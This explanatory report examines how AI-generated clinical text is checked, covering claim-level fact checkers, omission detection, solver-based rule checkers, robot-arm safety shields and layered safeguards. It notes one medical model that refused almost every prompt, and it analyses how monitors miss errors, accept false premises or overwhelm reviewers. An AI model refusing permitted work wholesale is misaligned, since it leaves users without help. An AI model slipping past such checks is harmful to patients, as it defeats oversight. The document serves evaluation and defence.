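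VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors, which often included information from conversations or from notes missing from the dataset. Even when the team merged the two negative verdicts, agreement on individual claims was 79.2%. If a doctor edits a draft to include something the patient said at the bedside, the checker may flag it even though it is true.

The main argument for automating the work is that it saves time. The clinicians spent 1,618 hours on 13,290 statements. With three labels per statement, that is about 2.4 minutes per label, or 49 minutes for one clinician to check a letter with 20 claims. *Artificial Authority*, a review of language models as judges in healthcare, describes a model that rated whole clinical summaries in 22 seconds each, while doctors took about ten minutes. That model scored overall qualities such as accuracy and organisation, which takes less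 time than checking every claim.

### Wrong passages and badly split claims

A search can miss the passage that supports a true claim. If it misses the only supporting passage for 10% of true claims, the checker will wrongly flag an average of two claims in a letter with 20 true ones. VeriFact's verdicts matched the clinicians' more often as it retrieved more facts, and the best versions retrieved 50 for each claim, the most that the team's hardware allowed. Combining embeddings with a search for matching words, then having another model rerank the results, also helped.

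Retrieving more passages can do harm if some are out of date. Suppose an old clinic letter records that the bisoprolol patient took 5 mg before she came into hospital. A search that finds the letter but misses the current drug chart would support the wrong dose. Chung and colleagues got better results overall by searching a patient's entire record than only the latest admission. For discharge doses, however, a hospital would do better to require an entry from the current chart.

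Splitting a text into separate claims can produce claims that were not in the original. One summary in the VeriFact study listed several tests, including a chest X-ray and an ultrasound of the heart, and then several conditions that they had ruled out. The model extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which such a scan cannot show. Leaving several facts together in one claim causes the opposite problem. If a checker treats "restarted bisoprolol at 5 mg once daily" as one claim and only the dose is wrong, a single verdict has to cover the wrong dose as well as the correct drug and frequency.

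Models also differ in how finely they split text. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *FactEHR*, found that Gemini extracted highly relevant and correct facts from clinical notes, while Llama 3 produced fewer facts and was inconsistent. According to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, that work showed one model can produce up to 2.6 times as many facts per sentence as another. If a letter has one error, splitting it into 10 claims scores it as 90% supported, while splitting it into 26 could score it as 96%. Two suppliers' scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same splitter. Li and colleagues labelled whole answers in OpenHalDet partly because smaller units are hard to define consistently across tasks.

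### Mistakes by the judge

The judge can reach the wrong verdict even with the right passage. In one VeriFact example, the claim was that a patient became confused because he took Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. The notes recorded the mix-up but attributed the confusion to an infection, and one note suggested that his pain medication might have contributed. VeriFact's verdict changed with how the software presented the retrieved facts, although the presentation made little difference across the whole dataset.

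The instructions can introduce errors too. One example in VeriFact's prompt describes a long-term blood sugar reading (HbA1c) of 6.8% as normal, although doctors usually diagnose diabetes at 6.5% or above. The example's verdict, that the reading does not support "poorly controlled diabetes", is still reasonable, but a judge that copied the reasoning could approve a false claim that a patient's blood sugar was normal.

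Developers can also make a judge stricter, but it will then raise more false alarms. When Vladika and colleagues added four worked examples to their prompts, which previously had none, the share of false claims caught rose from 44% to 78%, while the share of flags that were right fell from 95% to 61%. They accepted this because a later step could dismiss false alarms. But on the tumour-board questions, 17% of the true claims that the system wrongly flagged became false when it rewrote them. That figure may represent only one claim out of a total of six, but it is another reason not to let the system correct a dose automatically.

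### Facts that the letter leaves out

Checking each claim in a discharge letter against the source can't reveal a missing warning, because the letter contains no claim to check. Finding omissions requires starting from the source and checking whether each important fact appears in the letter. This works well for a drug list, since every drug on it should be in the letter. It works less well for ward notes, because most of them don't belong in a discharge letter and someone has to decide what matters.

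In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, senior doctors picked three key facts for each of 30 patients, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up visit. Ten language models then voted on whether a draft included each fact. On one set of drafts, their combined vote agreed with the majority of seven doctors at a kappa of 0.81, while a single doctor's average agreement with the other six was 0.67. With only 90 key facts, the difference could be due to chance, but the results support using the models in place of one doctor for this narrow question.

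Omissions were more common than contradictions in every system tested. When GPT-4o received all the notes in one prompt, its drafts contained 48% of the key facts. This rose to 65% when it wrote a first draft from the admission note and the last progress note, then added information from the other notes one at a time. Doctors picked the key facts from the original discharge summaries, so some of the missing facts may not have been in the notes.

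Contradictions affected 10% to 25% of the key facts, depending on the system. In one case, a patient had switched blood thinners, from fondaparinux to apixaban, but the draft described apixaban as a new treatment. A doctor reading the draft later might not realise that fondaparinux had been stopped, or ask why.

The method catches an omission only if a doctor has listed the missing fact. In routine use, a doctor would have to list the key facts for each patient before the check could run, and could forget the same warning that the model omitted.

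### When the record itself is wrong

VeriFact's prompt tells the judge to treat the patient's record as correct, so the judge should mark a mistyped dose copied from the notes as "supported". Copying and pasting between notes makes this worse, because the same mistake may appear in ten notes and look like ten confirmations. Chung and colleagues also warn that an error can remain in old notes after someone has corrected it in a newer one.

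A judge with medical knowledge might recognise some false statements in a record. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested this in a study published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. Doctors took real discharge notes and inserted one false recommendation into each. One told patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk to soothe it. The researchers also used 140 health myths from online forums and 300 short cases written by doctors. According to *accessing llm vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a trade-press summary, the basic prompt told the models to look for medically incorrect or invented information.

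Accounts of the study's size differ. *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the announcement from the hospital group Mount Sinai, gives nine models and more than a million prompts. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* and *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* both give 20 models and more than 3.4 million queries. Dennstädt reports that, with the basic prompts, the models accepted the false statement in 46.1% of cases when it was in a discharge note and 8.9% when it came from a forum. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) puts the overall acceptance rate at about 32%.

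The researchers conclude that confident clinical language makes models more likely to accept a false claim. The gap between notes and forums is only partial evidence for this, because the notes and forums contained different false claims. The advice in the notes to drink cold milk sounds more reasonable than some of the forum myths, one of which involved rectal garlic. Changes to the wording around the same claim are better evidence. Acceptance rose when the prompt said a senior clinician endorsed the claim, and fell to about one in eight when the prompt said many people believed it.

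The choice of model also mattered. GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false statements overall, while some others accepted more than 60%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged above 45%, and those with more than 30 billion were typically below 25%. Medical training did not reliably help. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt. These models are older than the leading products of late 2026, so a hospital should add false recommendations to test notes and measure how often its own judge accepts them.

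Checking claims against a second, independent source can expose some of these errors. A treatment guideline could contradict the advice about milk, even though the patient's notes support it. But 1.25 mg and 5 mg are both ordinary doses of bisoprolol, so a guideline would not show which one the doctor prescribed. If the drug chart contained the wrong dose, the hospital would need another record of the prescription, such as the original order.

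## Checking answers with formal rules

Treatment guidelines contain some rules that a program can apply exactly, such as a maximum dose per kilogram of body weight. A neural-symbolic system pairs a neural network with explicit rules or logic of this kind. The network handles ordinary language and images, which are hard to capture in rules, while the rules always produce the same result from the same facts.

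### Where the rules act

Many of these systems use a solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of formulas or proves that none exist. Developers can apply rules at four points:

| Design | Data flow |
|---|---|
| Constrained generation | Notes → model → rules block forbidden tokens → letter |
| Solver | Question → model translates it into logic → solver → answer |
| Checker | Notes → model → draft → translation into logic → solver → accept, reject or ask a person |
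| Shield | Camera image → model → planned movement → rules change it if it is unsafe → motors |

Constrained generation works token by token. The software sets the probability of every token that would break a rule to zero and rescales the others:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ / Σ pⱼ over all permitted tokens j

Suppose a rule caps the dose at 2.5 mg for patients who have just restarted bisoprolol. In the earlier example, this leaves only 2.5 mg, with a probability of 0.25, and the correct dose, 1.25 mg, with a probability of 0.12. Rescaling these probabilities to sum to 1 gives 0.68 and 0.32. The dose in every letter is now within the cap, but in about two in three letters it is still wrong. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) makes the same point about current tools, which enforce a text's structure but do little to check its meaning against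 a source.

Putting a rule in the prompt is weaker still, because the model can fail to follow it. *VERAFI* (2025) describes a system for financial questions that gives the model formal rules as guidance instead of checking the finished answer against them.

### Letting a solver do the reasoning

An early system of the second kind used the language model mainly as a translator. In one example from Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, Karen binge-watches every popular Netflix show, and she downloads a Netflix show if and only if she binge-watches it. She doesn't download "Black Mirror", which is a Netflix show. GPT-4 turned these statements into formulas:

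popular(x) → binge(x)
binge(x) ↔ download(x)
not download(Black Mirror)

A solver can work backwards from the last line. Karen didn't download the show, so she didn't binge-watch it, so it isn't popular.

The team tested the system on five sets of logic problems. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy when it answered directly, when it reasoned step by step in words, and when it used a solver:

| Problems | Direct | Step by step | Logic-LM | Translations that ran |
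|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 77.4% | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% |
| FOLIO | 69.1% | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% |
| LogicalDeduction | 71.3% | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | 33.3% | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% |

The solver helped on four of the five datasets, and on ProofWriter its advantage was largest for problems that needed the most steps. On PrOntoQA, it did worse than step-by-step reasoning. Every translation for that dataset ran, so some must have had the wrong meaning.

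On the law school questions, only a third of the translations ran. For the rest, the system reasoned step by step in words instead of using a solver. Even when a translation ran, the answer was right only 60% of the time. In one error that Pan and colleagues examined, GPT-4 had confused "below" with "above".

Sending the solver's error messages back to the model repaired some translations. On FOLIO, this raised the share of translations that ran from 79.9% to 85.8%, but accuracy among those that ran fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. An error message can show that a formula is malformed, but not that a well-formed formula has the wrong meaning. These models date from 2023, and newer ones probably translate better, but a solver still can't detect mistakes in meaning.

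### A dose rule, step by step

A checker lets the model write the letter as usual and tests the result. Take an invented rule that a single dose of some drug must be at most 10 mg per kilogram. A pharmacist approves this formal version:

allowed ↔ dose ≤ 10 × weight

The draft letter says that a child weighing 20 kg can take 250 mg. A language model translates this into two premises, weight = 20 and dose = 250, and a conclusion, "allowed". The solver then searches twice for values that satisfy both the rule and the premises, once with the dose allowed and once with it forbidden. The two searches determine the result:

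| Premises | Can the dose be allowed? | Can it be forbidden? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg, 250 mg | No | Yes | Invalid |
| 20 kg, 150 mg | Yes | No | Valid |
| Weight missing, 250 mg | Yes | Yes | Undetermined |
| Both 20 kg and 30 kg, 250 mg | No | No | Impossible |

The limit for a 20 kg child is 200 mg, so the checker rejects 250 mg. When the weight is missing, the solver can return an example of each outcome, such as 20 kg, where the dose is forbidden, and 30 kg, where it is allowed. These examples show the doctor that the answer depends on the weight. The last row needs its own result because anything follows from contradictory premises. A checker that tested only whether the dose could be forbidden would find no such case and approve the dose.

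If the software misreads the child's weight as 30 kg, the limit becomes 300 mg and the solver proves that 250 mg is allowed. The proof is valid, but its premise is false, and the child gets 12.5 mg per kilogram of actual weight. The solver can't detect the error because it has only the weight it was given. Supplying the weight from two separate records would help, because the solver would return "impossible" if they disagreed.

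Developers of these systems acknowledge the limit. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which checks the actions of software agents, describes its guarantees as "relative to the formal specification and trusted inputs". A system can at least show people which inputs it relies on. In *VERICOT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026) translate each step of a model's reasoning into logic and list its premises. If a patient's weight were wrong, it would appear in that list, where a nurse could check it.

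### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

Amazon sells a checker of this kind as part of its cloud service. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works and updates a 2025 version by Bayless, Buliani and colleagues. Language models first translate a company's policy document into rules, which experts can inspect and correct. When a chatbot answers a customer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and conclusions. A solver compares the translations, and by default the system gives a verdict only if all three agree.

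One example is an invented park that charges $50 for admission and 25% less in the low season. It also sells $1 credits for $0.60 each. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot says no. This is correct if she doesn't use credits, because the price is $35.75 after the ordinary 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax. Using credits cuts the discount to 25%, but 15 of them bring the total down to about $35.34, which she can afford. The checker returned "undetermined" and showed a case with credits and one without. Two of Anthropic's Claude models had judged the chatbot's answer valid.

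For the main test, the team used 563 questions and answers about policy documents, 377 valid and 186 not. They ran each three times, which gave 1,689 decisions, and nobody corrected the automatically translated rules. The table compares the system with some of the alternatives they tested:

| Method | Valid answers approved | Wrong approvals | Share of approvals that were wrong | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
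| Amazon's checker, three translations | 14.9% | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| Amazon's checker, one translation | 28.0% | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% |
| LINC (another solver-based system) | 6.6% | 1 | 1.3% | 99.9% |
| Logic-LM | 18.6% | 33 | 13.6% | 98.0% |
| Three language models as judges | 32.4% | 30 | 7.6% | 98.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 86.3% | 118 | 10.8% | 93.0% |

An and colleagues define soundness as 1 minus the share of all decisions that were wrong approvals, which gives 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. The chance that an approved answer was right was lower, at 94.4%. Soundness is high partly because the system rarely approves anything, and a checker that approved nothing would score 100%. The judges' approvals were only slightly more often wrong, although the judges approved twice as many valid answers.

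Soundness also depends on how many answers are wrong before checking. If 98% of a hospital's dose lines are right, approving every line without checking would score 98% for soundness. If Amazon's rates carried over to 1,000 such lines, the checker would approve about 146 correct lines and, on average, fewer than one of the 20 wrong ones. Its approvals would be trustworthy, but doctors would still have to check the other 850 or so lines.

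An and colleagues defend this trade-off because a wrong approval does more harm in a regulated industry than an unnecessary referral to a person. They prefer soundness to the share of approvals that are right because their customers wanted to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. They also show that a model can use the solver's feedback to revise rejected answers. On policies from six businesses, three revisions raised the share of answers the checker approved from 9% to 46%. However, the checker itself judged the revised answers, and each revision gives a wrong answer another chance to be approved because of a translation error.

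Amazon evaluated its own product on a dataset that it has not released. The three runs of each question are not independent, so the 10 wrong approvals could come from as few as four questions. The team made the wrong answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition or reversing a claim, and acknowledges that real models may make different mistakes. Checking an answer takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

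### Logic for the inputs, similarity for the text

Sigloch and Benzmüller use formal logic for a narrower job. Their system, HAIMEDA, helps an expert in Germany write reports on damaged medical devices, which courts and insurers rely on. Before the language model writes anything, the software checks that the necessary facts are present. One rule for describing the damage has this form:

(device type and serial number and category) or (category and damage description and party involved)

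If neither half is satisfied, the software doesn't call the model. A discharge system could similarly refuse to draft a dose line unless it has a drug chart that lists the dose, which would have prevented the bisoprolol error.

After the model has written a chapter, the software compares dates, numbers and identifiers with the source by matching patterns. It compares whole statements by their similarity in meaning, because formal logic can't express most of them. The team planted false content in some test reports, removed facts from others, and ran each component 100 times:

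| What the software checked | Method | False content found | Missing content found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required inputs | Logic | – | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | Patterns | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | Rules about meaning | 76% | 90% |
| Statements | Similarity | 72% | 65% |

The perfect score applies only to the required inputs. Even with exact pattern matching, the software missed 17% of the false dates, numbers and identifiers. Sigloch and Benzmüller point out that results depend on how well the patterns cover the subject. The table also omits false alarms, so it doesn't show how much correct text the expert would have to recheck.

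The expert wrote three reports with the system and three without it. With the system, his working time fell by 30%, but his final review took twice as long. A trial with one person and six reports is too small to show how much time other users would save. The team also did not measure whether he came to trust the drafts too readily.

### A shield for a robot arm

A shield checks each movement just before a machine makes it. In *VLSA* (2025), Hu, Liu and colleagues describe AEGIS, a shield for robot arms that a vision-language-action model controls. A second model looks at the camera image and names the obstacle most likely to be in the way. Other software locates it with depth cameras and encloses it in an egg-shaped region called an ellipsoid. A second ellipsoid encloses the robot's hand. The shield then solves

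minimise |u − u_model|² subject to dh/dt ≥ −10h

Here u_model is the movement the model outputs, u is the movement the robot makes, and h is the distance between the ellipsoids. The rule lowers the hand's maximum approach speed as it gets closer to the obstacle. The limit is 0.5 metres per second at 5 cm and 0.1 at 1 cm. If the model outputs a movement towards the obstacle at 0.3 metres per second when the hand is 1 cm away, the shield reduces the approach speed to 0.1. A hand that always moved at the limit would keep getting closer but never touch the obstacle. If the model's movement satisfies the rule, the shield leaves it unchanged.

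The team ran 1,600 simulated attempts at household tasks with obstacles in the way:

| | Attempts without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| Model with shield | 68.9% | 67.5% |

The calculation took less than 2% of each control cycle. But the robot still collided with something in 31% of attempts, despite a mathematical guarantee against collisions. The guarantee assumes that the software has identified the right obstacle and that each ellipsoid fully encloses its object. Hu and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions mainly to failures of these assumptions, such as choosing the wrong obstacle or underestimating its size. The shield also protects only the hand, so other parts of the arm could hit something.

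The shield can also cause distribution shift. To avoid an obstacle, it may lift the arm to a height that was rare in the model's training data, and the model may then move erratically and fail to finish the task. On the longest tasks, completion fell from 54.3% to 46.3% with the shield. The team suggests adding such positions to the training data.

A shield evaluates one movement at a time, so it may not detect that the whole task is dangerous. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) therefore proposes checking the command before the robot starts, using rules drawn from two international safety standards. On 230 test tasks, this check reduced the number of unsafe or faulty commands that the robot system accepted.

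### Can rules make generative AI dependable?

Gaur and Sheth (2023) argue in *Building Trustworthy NeuroSymbolic AI Systems* that medicine and other critical uses need both learned models and explicit knowledge. Doctors already work from written guidelines, so a system that follows the same guidelines can explain its decisions in terms they understand. In one of their tests, GPT-3.5 gave an unsafe reply to a distressed user in 6 of 20 attempts, despite an instruction that should have prevented it. This is good evidence that instructions alone are unreliable, but it does not show how much safer a system with formal rules would be.

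Explicit rules can also show why a checker rejected an answer, which a probe's risk score of 0.75 cannot. Amazon's team translated an airline's refund policy into formal rules and tested the claim that a passenger denied boarding could get a refund. The checker returned "impossible" and identified two conflicting rules. One denied a refund to anyone who didn't travel if the flight operated, and the other granted a refund to passengers denied boarding. An expert could see at once that the first rule lacked an exception.

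The best argument for formal rules is that a proof covers cases nobody has tested. Testing can support a very strict limit on the error rate only with hundreds of thousands of error-free cases, whereas a program that correctly applies the 10 mg rule enforces it for every weight and dose it receives. Critics generally accept this but argue that most dangerous errors occur before the solver starts, in the translation, the rules or the facts.

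Translation errors can be hard to notice because a wrong formula often gives the right verdict. If the translator writes a dose limit of 12 mg per kilogram instead of 10, the checker still rejects 250 mg for a 20 kg child, but it wrongly accepts 230 mg. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues study such errors in *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026). Given a correct reference formula, a solver can expose them by searching for a case that satisfies only one of the two formulas. In practice there is no reference formula, so the team trained a language model to estimate whether a translation is correct. On 950 translations, its AUROC was 0.961, compared with 0.863 for a vote among five translations. It was 0.955 after the team removed problems whose text also appeared in training.

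Redundant translation is the simplest remedy, and in Amazon's test it reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10. It fails when all the models misread a sentence in the same way. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) instead orders the possible translations from strict to loose. For example, a guideline might tell doctors to check kidney function before giving a drug. The strictest reading might require a test within 24 hours, a looser one a test within seven days, and the loosest any earlier test. The software starts from a strict reading that satisfies the guideline and queries a language model only about the patients that the next reading would add, such as someone tested five days ago. If the language model classifies these cases as compliant too, the software moves to the looser reading. Otherwise it stops. A mistaken "no" makes the rule stricter than necessary but doesn't let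 an unsafe case through.

In 20 cloud security cases that experts judged, this method never chose a rule that was too loose, while a majority vote did so in 25% of them. In 152 further cases, the team checked only the choices that a language model had flagged and confirmed that three were unsafe. The method's mathematical guarantee holds only if the language model never wrongly answers "yes". Both this method and the trained verifier reduce translation errors, but the safety of the whole system still depends on a measured error rate.

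Rules can also be incomplete or mistaken. The 10 mg rule would accept 200 mg every hour, or a dose of a drug to which the child is allergic. Experts can find some of these gaps by reviewing the rules. After several hours of such work on the airline's policy, Amazon's checker approved 45.5% of valid answers, up from 25%, and its wrong approvals fell from two to none. But the test contained only 18 answers that it should have rejected, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 15%. The team also held out only a third of the test questions, so the rest may have influenced the revision.

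Software can help with the review. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), which includes safety questions about dialysis machines, uses a solver to test whether each rule's conditions can ever arise, whether anything could break the rule, and whether all the rules can hold at once. These tests can find a contradiction, but they can't detect a missing rule, such as one about allergies.

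Many medical judgements are hard to state as formal rules, such as whether a letter will reassure a worried family or whether a treatment is "appropriate". Amazon's team reports difficulty even with tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions. Rules about the order of events, such as stopping a blood thinner before an operation and restarting it afterwards, usually need a special notation called temporal logic. Quansah and Bonnah (2026) note in *NeuroNL2LTL* that translating into this notation takes expertise, and that fixed templates make the translation more reliable but limit what it can express. It is best to formalise only the parts that are exact and would be dangerous to get wrong. A hospital can check doses with rules, compare the other claims with the patient's records, and leave the tone of the letter to the doctor.

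Checking and maintaining the rules adds to the work. Amazon's software produced 1,467 rules with 1,968 variables from a 274-page document. At two minutes a rule, an expert would need almost 49 hours to read them all once, without considering how they interact. Guidelines also change, and an outdated rule can reject correct treatment or approve treatment that doctors no longer consider safe. Advocates reply that a hospital can reuse the same rules for every letter, which spreads the work over many letters. It can also keep a set of test cases and rerun them after each change, as programmers do, so that experts can concentrate on the rules that changed.

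The hardest objection concerns situations nobody foresaw. Suppose a hospital introduces a drug whose dose depends on the child's body surface area, and no rule mentions it. A checker that blocks only proven violations will let any dose through, while one that approves only what it can prove will refer every such dose to a doctor. The second policy is much safer, but under it Amazon's checker approved only 14.9% of valid answers. A robot can't always wait for a person, so its rules have to adapt as it moves. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a shield that updates its constraints as obstacles move, with collision rates up to 43% lower than those of earlier shields. Even this shield can account only for the kinds of danger its designers chose to measure, so one built to prevent collisions would not stop a robot from handing a patient the wrong medicine.

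## What combined safeguards still miss

Every check described so far misses some errors, so a hospital would use several together. The number of errors that remain depends on whether the checks miss errors in the same letters and on how carefully a doctor reads the letters that pass.

### From the patient's record to a signed letter

The discharge system could take each patient through these stages:

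| Stage | What happens | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Input monitor | Software holds back records unlike the hospital's test records, such as a two-year-old's | An ordinary adult whose notes omit a dose |
| Required facts | Software confirms that it has a drug chart before it calls the model | A chart with a mistyped dose |
| Output checks | Software compares the draft's doses with the chart and its other claims with the notes | A missing warning, which leaves no claim to check |
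| Abstention | The system leaves doubtful lines blank | A wrong line that every check scored as safe |
| Fallback | Ordinary software copies the drug chart into a template, and a doctor writes the rest | Mistakes in the chart or by a hurried doctor |
| Human review | A doctor corrects and signs the letter | A plausible error that the doctor has no reason to doubt |

The fallback takes staff time. If 5% of 2,000 monthly letters go to the fallback, doctors write 100 letters a month mostly by hand. If a new record format makes the input monitor reject 40%, they have to write 800, and a busy ward might switch the monitor off.

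Stanford Health Care tried MedAgentBrief, a system with several of these stages, for ten weeks on a ward with 11 senior doctors. It used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a summary of each hospital stay, refine it and check it for hallucinations. It also linked each statement to its source note, and doctors could use, edit or ignore the drafts, according to the medical reference service epocrates. In a sample of 100 summaries, doctors found omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, according to the trade site TechTarget. They judged that 88% had no potential for harm.

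Stanford University (2026) describes the summaries as safe, with rare errors, which is fair for the hallucinations but not for the omissions. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, which lists the pilot among its evidence, reports one summary that could have caused moderate harm. With one case in 100, the true rate could be as high as about 5%.

### Why a good detector can overload its reviewers

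Suppose a month's letters contain 10,000 statements, of which 150 are wrong. A detector catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct statements:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Correct | 985 | 8,865 | 9,850 |
| Total | 1,105 | 8,895 | 10,000 |

Only about one alarm in nine is real. If each takes 2.4 minutes to check, the clinicians' pace in the VeriFact study, checking them all takes 44 hours. That is much less than the 400 hours needed to check every statement, but reviewers would spend 39 of the 44 hours on correct statements.

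The share of alarms that are real is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of statements that are wrong, s is the share of errors the detector catches, and f is the share of correct statements it flags. If a better model makes only 15 errors in 10,000 statements, and s and f stay the same, about one alarm in 84 is real. The letters are safer, but the alarms are much easier to ignore.

Suppose a hospital's detector flags 120 of 150 errors, and reviewers read only the flagged text and correct 90% of the errors in it. That leaves 42 errors: 12 that were flagged and 30 that the detector missed. If long runs of false alarms lower the reviewers' success rate to 60%, 78 errors remain. Doctors who read every line without a detector and caught 70% of the errors would leave 45. The hospital therefore has to measure how the detector and its reviewers perform together.

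A second automatic check on the flagged statements can reduce the number of alarms to review. For instance, a program might look up each statement in the patient's record and clear 90% of the false alarms, but also wrongly clear 5% of the real ones. About 213 alarms would remain, 114 of them real, and the system would miss 36 errors instead of 30.

### When checks fail on the same cases

The alternative is to flag a statement if either of two checks objects. If each check misses 20% of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, or 6 of the 150 errors. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second check adds nothing, and 30 remain. In general, the chance that both miss an error is

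m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. With a correlation of 0.5, both checks miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% of the errors, three times the 4% they would both miss if their misses were independent. Using both checks also raises the number of false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 10% of correct statements independently, together they flag 19%, or about 1,870 statements.

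Adding more checks may barely help if some errors are invisible to all of them. Suppose this applies to 10% of errors, and the checks miss the rest independently, at a rate that still gives each check a miss rate of 20%:

| Number of checks | Missed if fully independent | Missed if 10% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.0% |

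Every check that relies on the drug chart will miss a wrong dose on the chart itself, and comparing a model's drafts won't catch an error that appears in all of them. A hospital can look for these gaps by running all its checks on the same set of labelled errors and counting the errors that every check misses.

Even if the checker is a different model, its mistakes may not be independent of those made by the model it checks. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, four models summarised reports of stroke treatment, and each had a hallucination rate of 23% to 25%. Three-quarters of the hallucinations were about which side the blood vessel was on or which vessel the doctors had reopened. These figures don't show whether the models failed on the same reports, but a checker that also confuses left and right would be a poor choice for this task.

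Added safeguards have had modest effects in medical tests, removing roughly 40% of the errors they targeted in two studies. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, several language-model agents worked on each stroke case, which lowered the average hallucination rate from 33.6% to 20.6% and the omission rate from 38.5% to 24.5% compared with a single model. Market Business News' *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* reports a Mount Sinai experiment that gave unsafe clinical instructions to 20 openly available models. Short reminders to verify or escalate such requests cut harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1%. The reminder study used prepared multiple-choice cases and does not estimate the risk in hospitals.

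A safeguard can also add errors. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of a note-writing system that first extracted single facts from a conversation and then wrote the note from them. Compared with a version that wrote the note directly, this increased major hallucinations from 4 to 25 in 25 notes and major omissions from 24 to 47.

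Alarms can appear in the wrong cases. Mount Sinai researchers tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, with 60 patient scenarios and 960 interactions. According to *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety* in Becker's Hospital Review, the service underestimated the urgency of more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. Its suicide-risk alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when a user described a specific plan for self-harm. Someone who relies on an alert that fails to appear could be worse off than someone who knows the service has no such alert.

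### Error rates in medical text, and how serious the errors are

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to a review of 30 studies cited in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*. Differences in models, tasks and definitions may explain much of this range. Only two of the studies tested their system on external data, and only one analysed the risk to patients.

*Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested 11 models on seven tasks involving medical reasoning and finding biomedical information. It counted false, illogical or unsupported output as a hallucination if it could change a clinical decision. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for the seven general models and 51.3% for the four models specialised in medicine. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 19 to 31 percentage points.

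The paper concludes that safety comes from broad knowledge and reasoning ability rather than narrow medical training. The comparison can't establish this, because the models also differ in size. MedGemma, one of the specialised models, is a small open model, while the general group includes Gemini 2.5 Pro. The result is still a good reason not to assume that specialising a model for medicine makes it safer.

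Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 87.6% to more than 97%. Doctors who examined the remaining hallucinations traced 64% to 72% of them to mistakes about cause or time rather than missing knowledge. Checking each claim separately can miss these mistakes. Suppose doctors stopped a patient's ramipril because of a cough, and her kidney function worsened two days later. If a generated letter says they stopped it because her kidney function had worsened, a checker that splits the sentence into "the doctors stopped ramipril" and "her kidney function worsened" will approve both.

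Asgari and colleagues graded errors by their possible effect on patients. They had GPT-4 write notes from 25 practice consultations and repeated this with 18 versions of the prompts and software. Two clinicians compared each note with the conversation, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was major if it could change the diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected.

| | Sentences | Major | Major, per 100 notes |
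|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated in the notes | 191 of 12,999 (1.47%) | 84 (44%) | 19 |
| Omitted from the conversation | 1,712 of 49,590 (3.45%) | 286 (17%) | 64 |

The notes contained over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a hospital that checked only for invented content would miss most of the serious errors. A hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, as the paper emphasises, but omissions were much more common. Of the hallucinations, 30% were negations, which reversed or denied something said in the consultation. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, where a colleague or patient may act on them directly.

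Two of the better versions show how much the prompt matters. One produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes, while the other produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. Asgari and colleagues call such results better than human performance, citing an earlier study in which doctors averaged one error and four omissions per note. That comparison is weak because different people counted the errors under different rules. The team also tuned and tested its prompts on the same 25 consultations, so error rates could be higher on new patients. Even without that problem, finding no major omissions in 25 notes is consistent with a true rate of major omissions in about 11% of notes.

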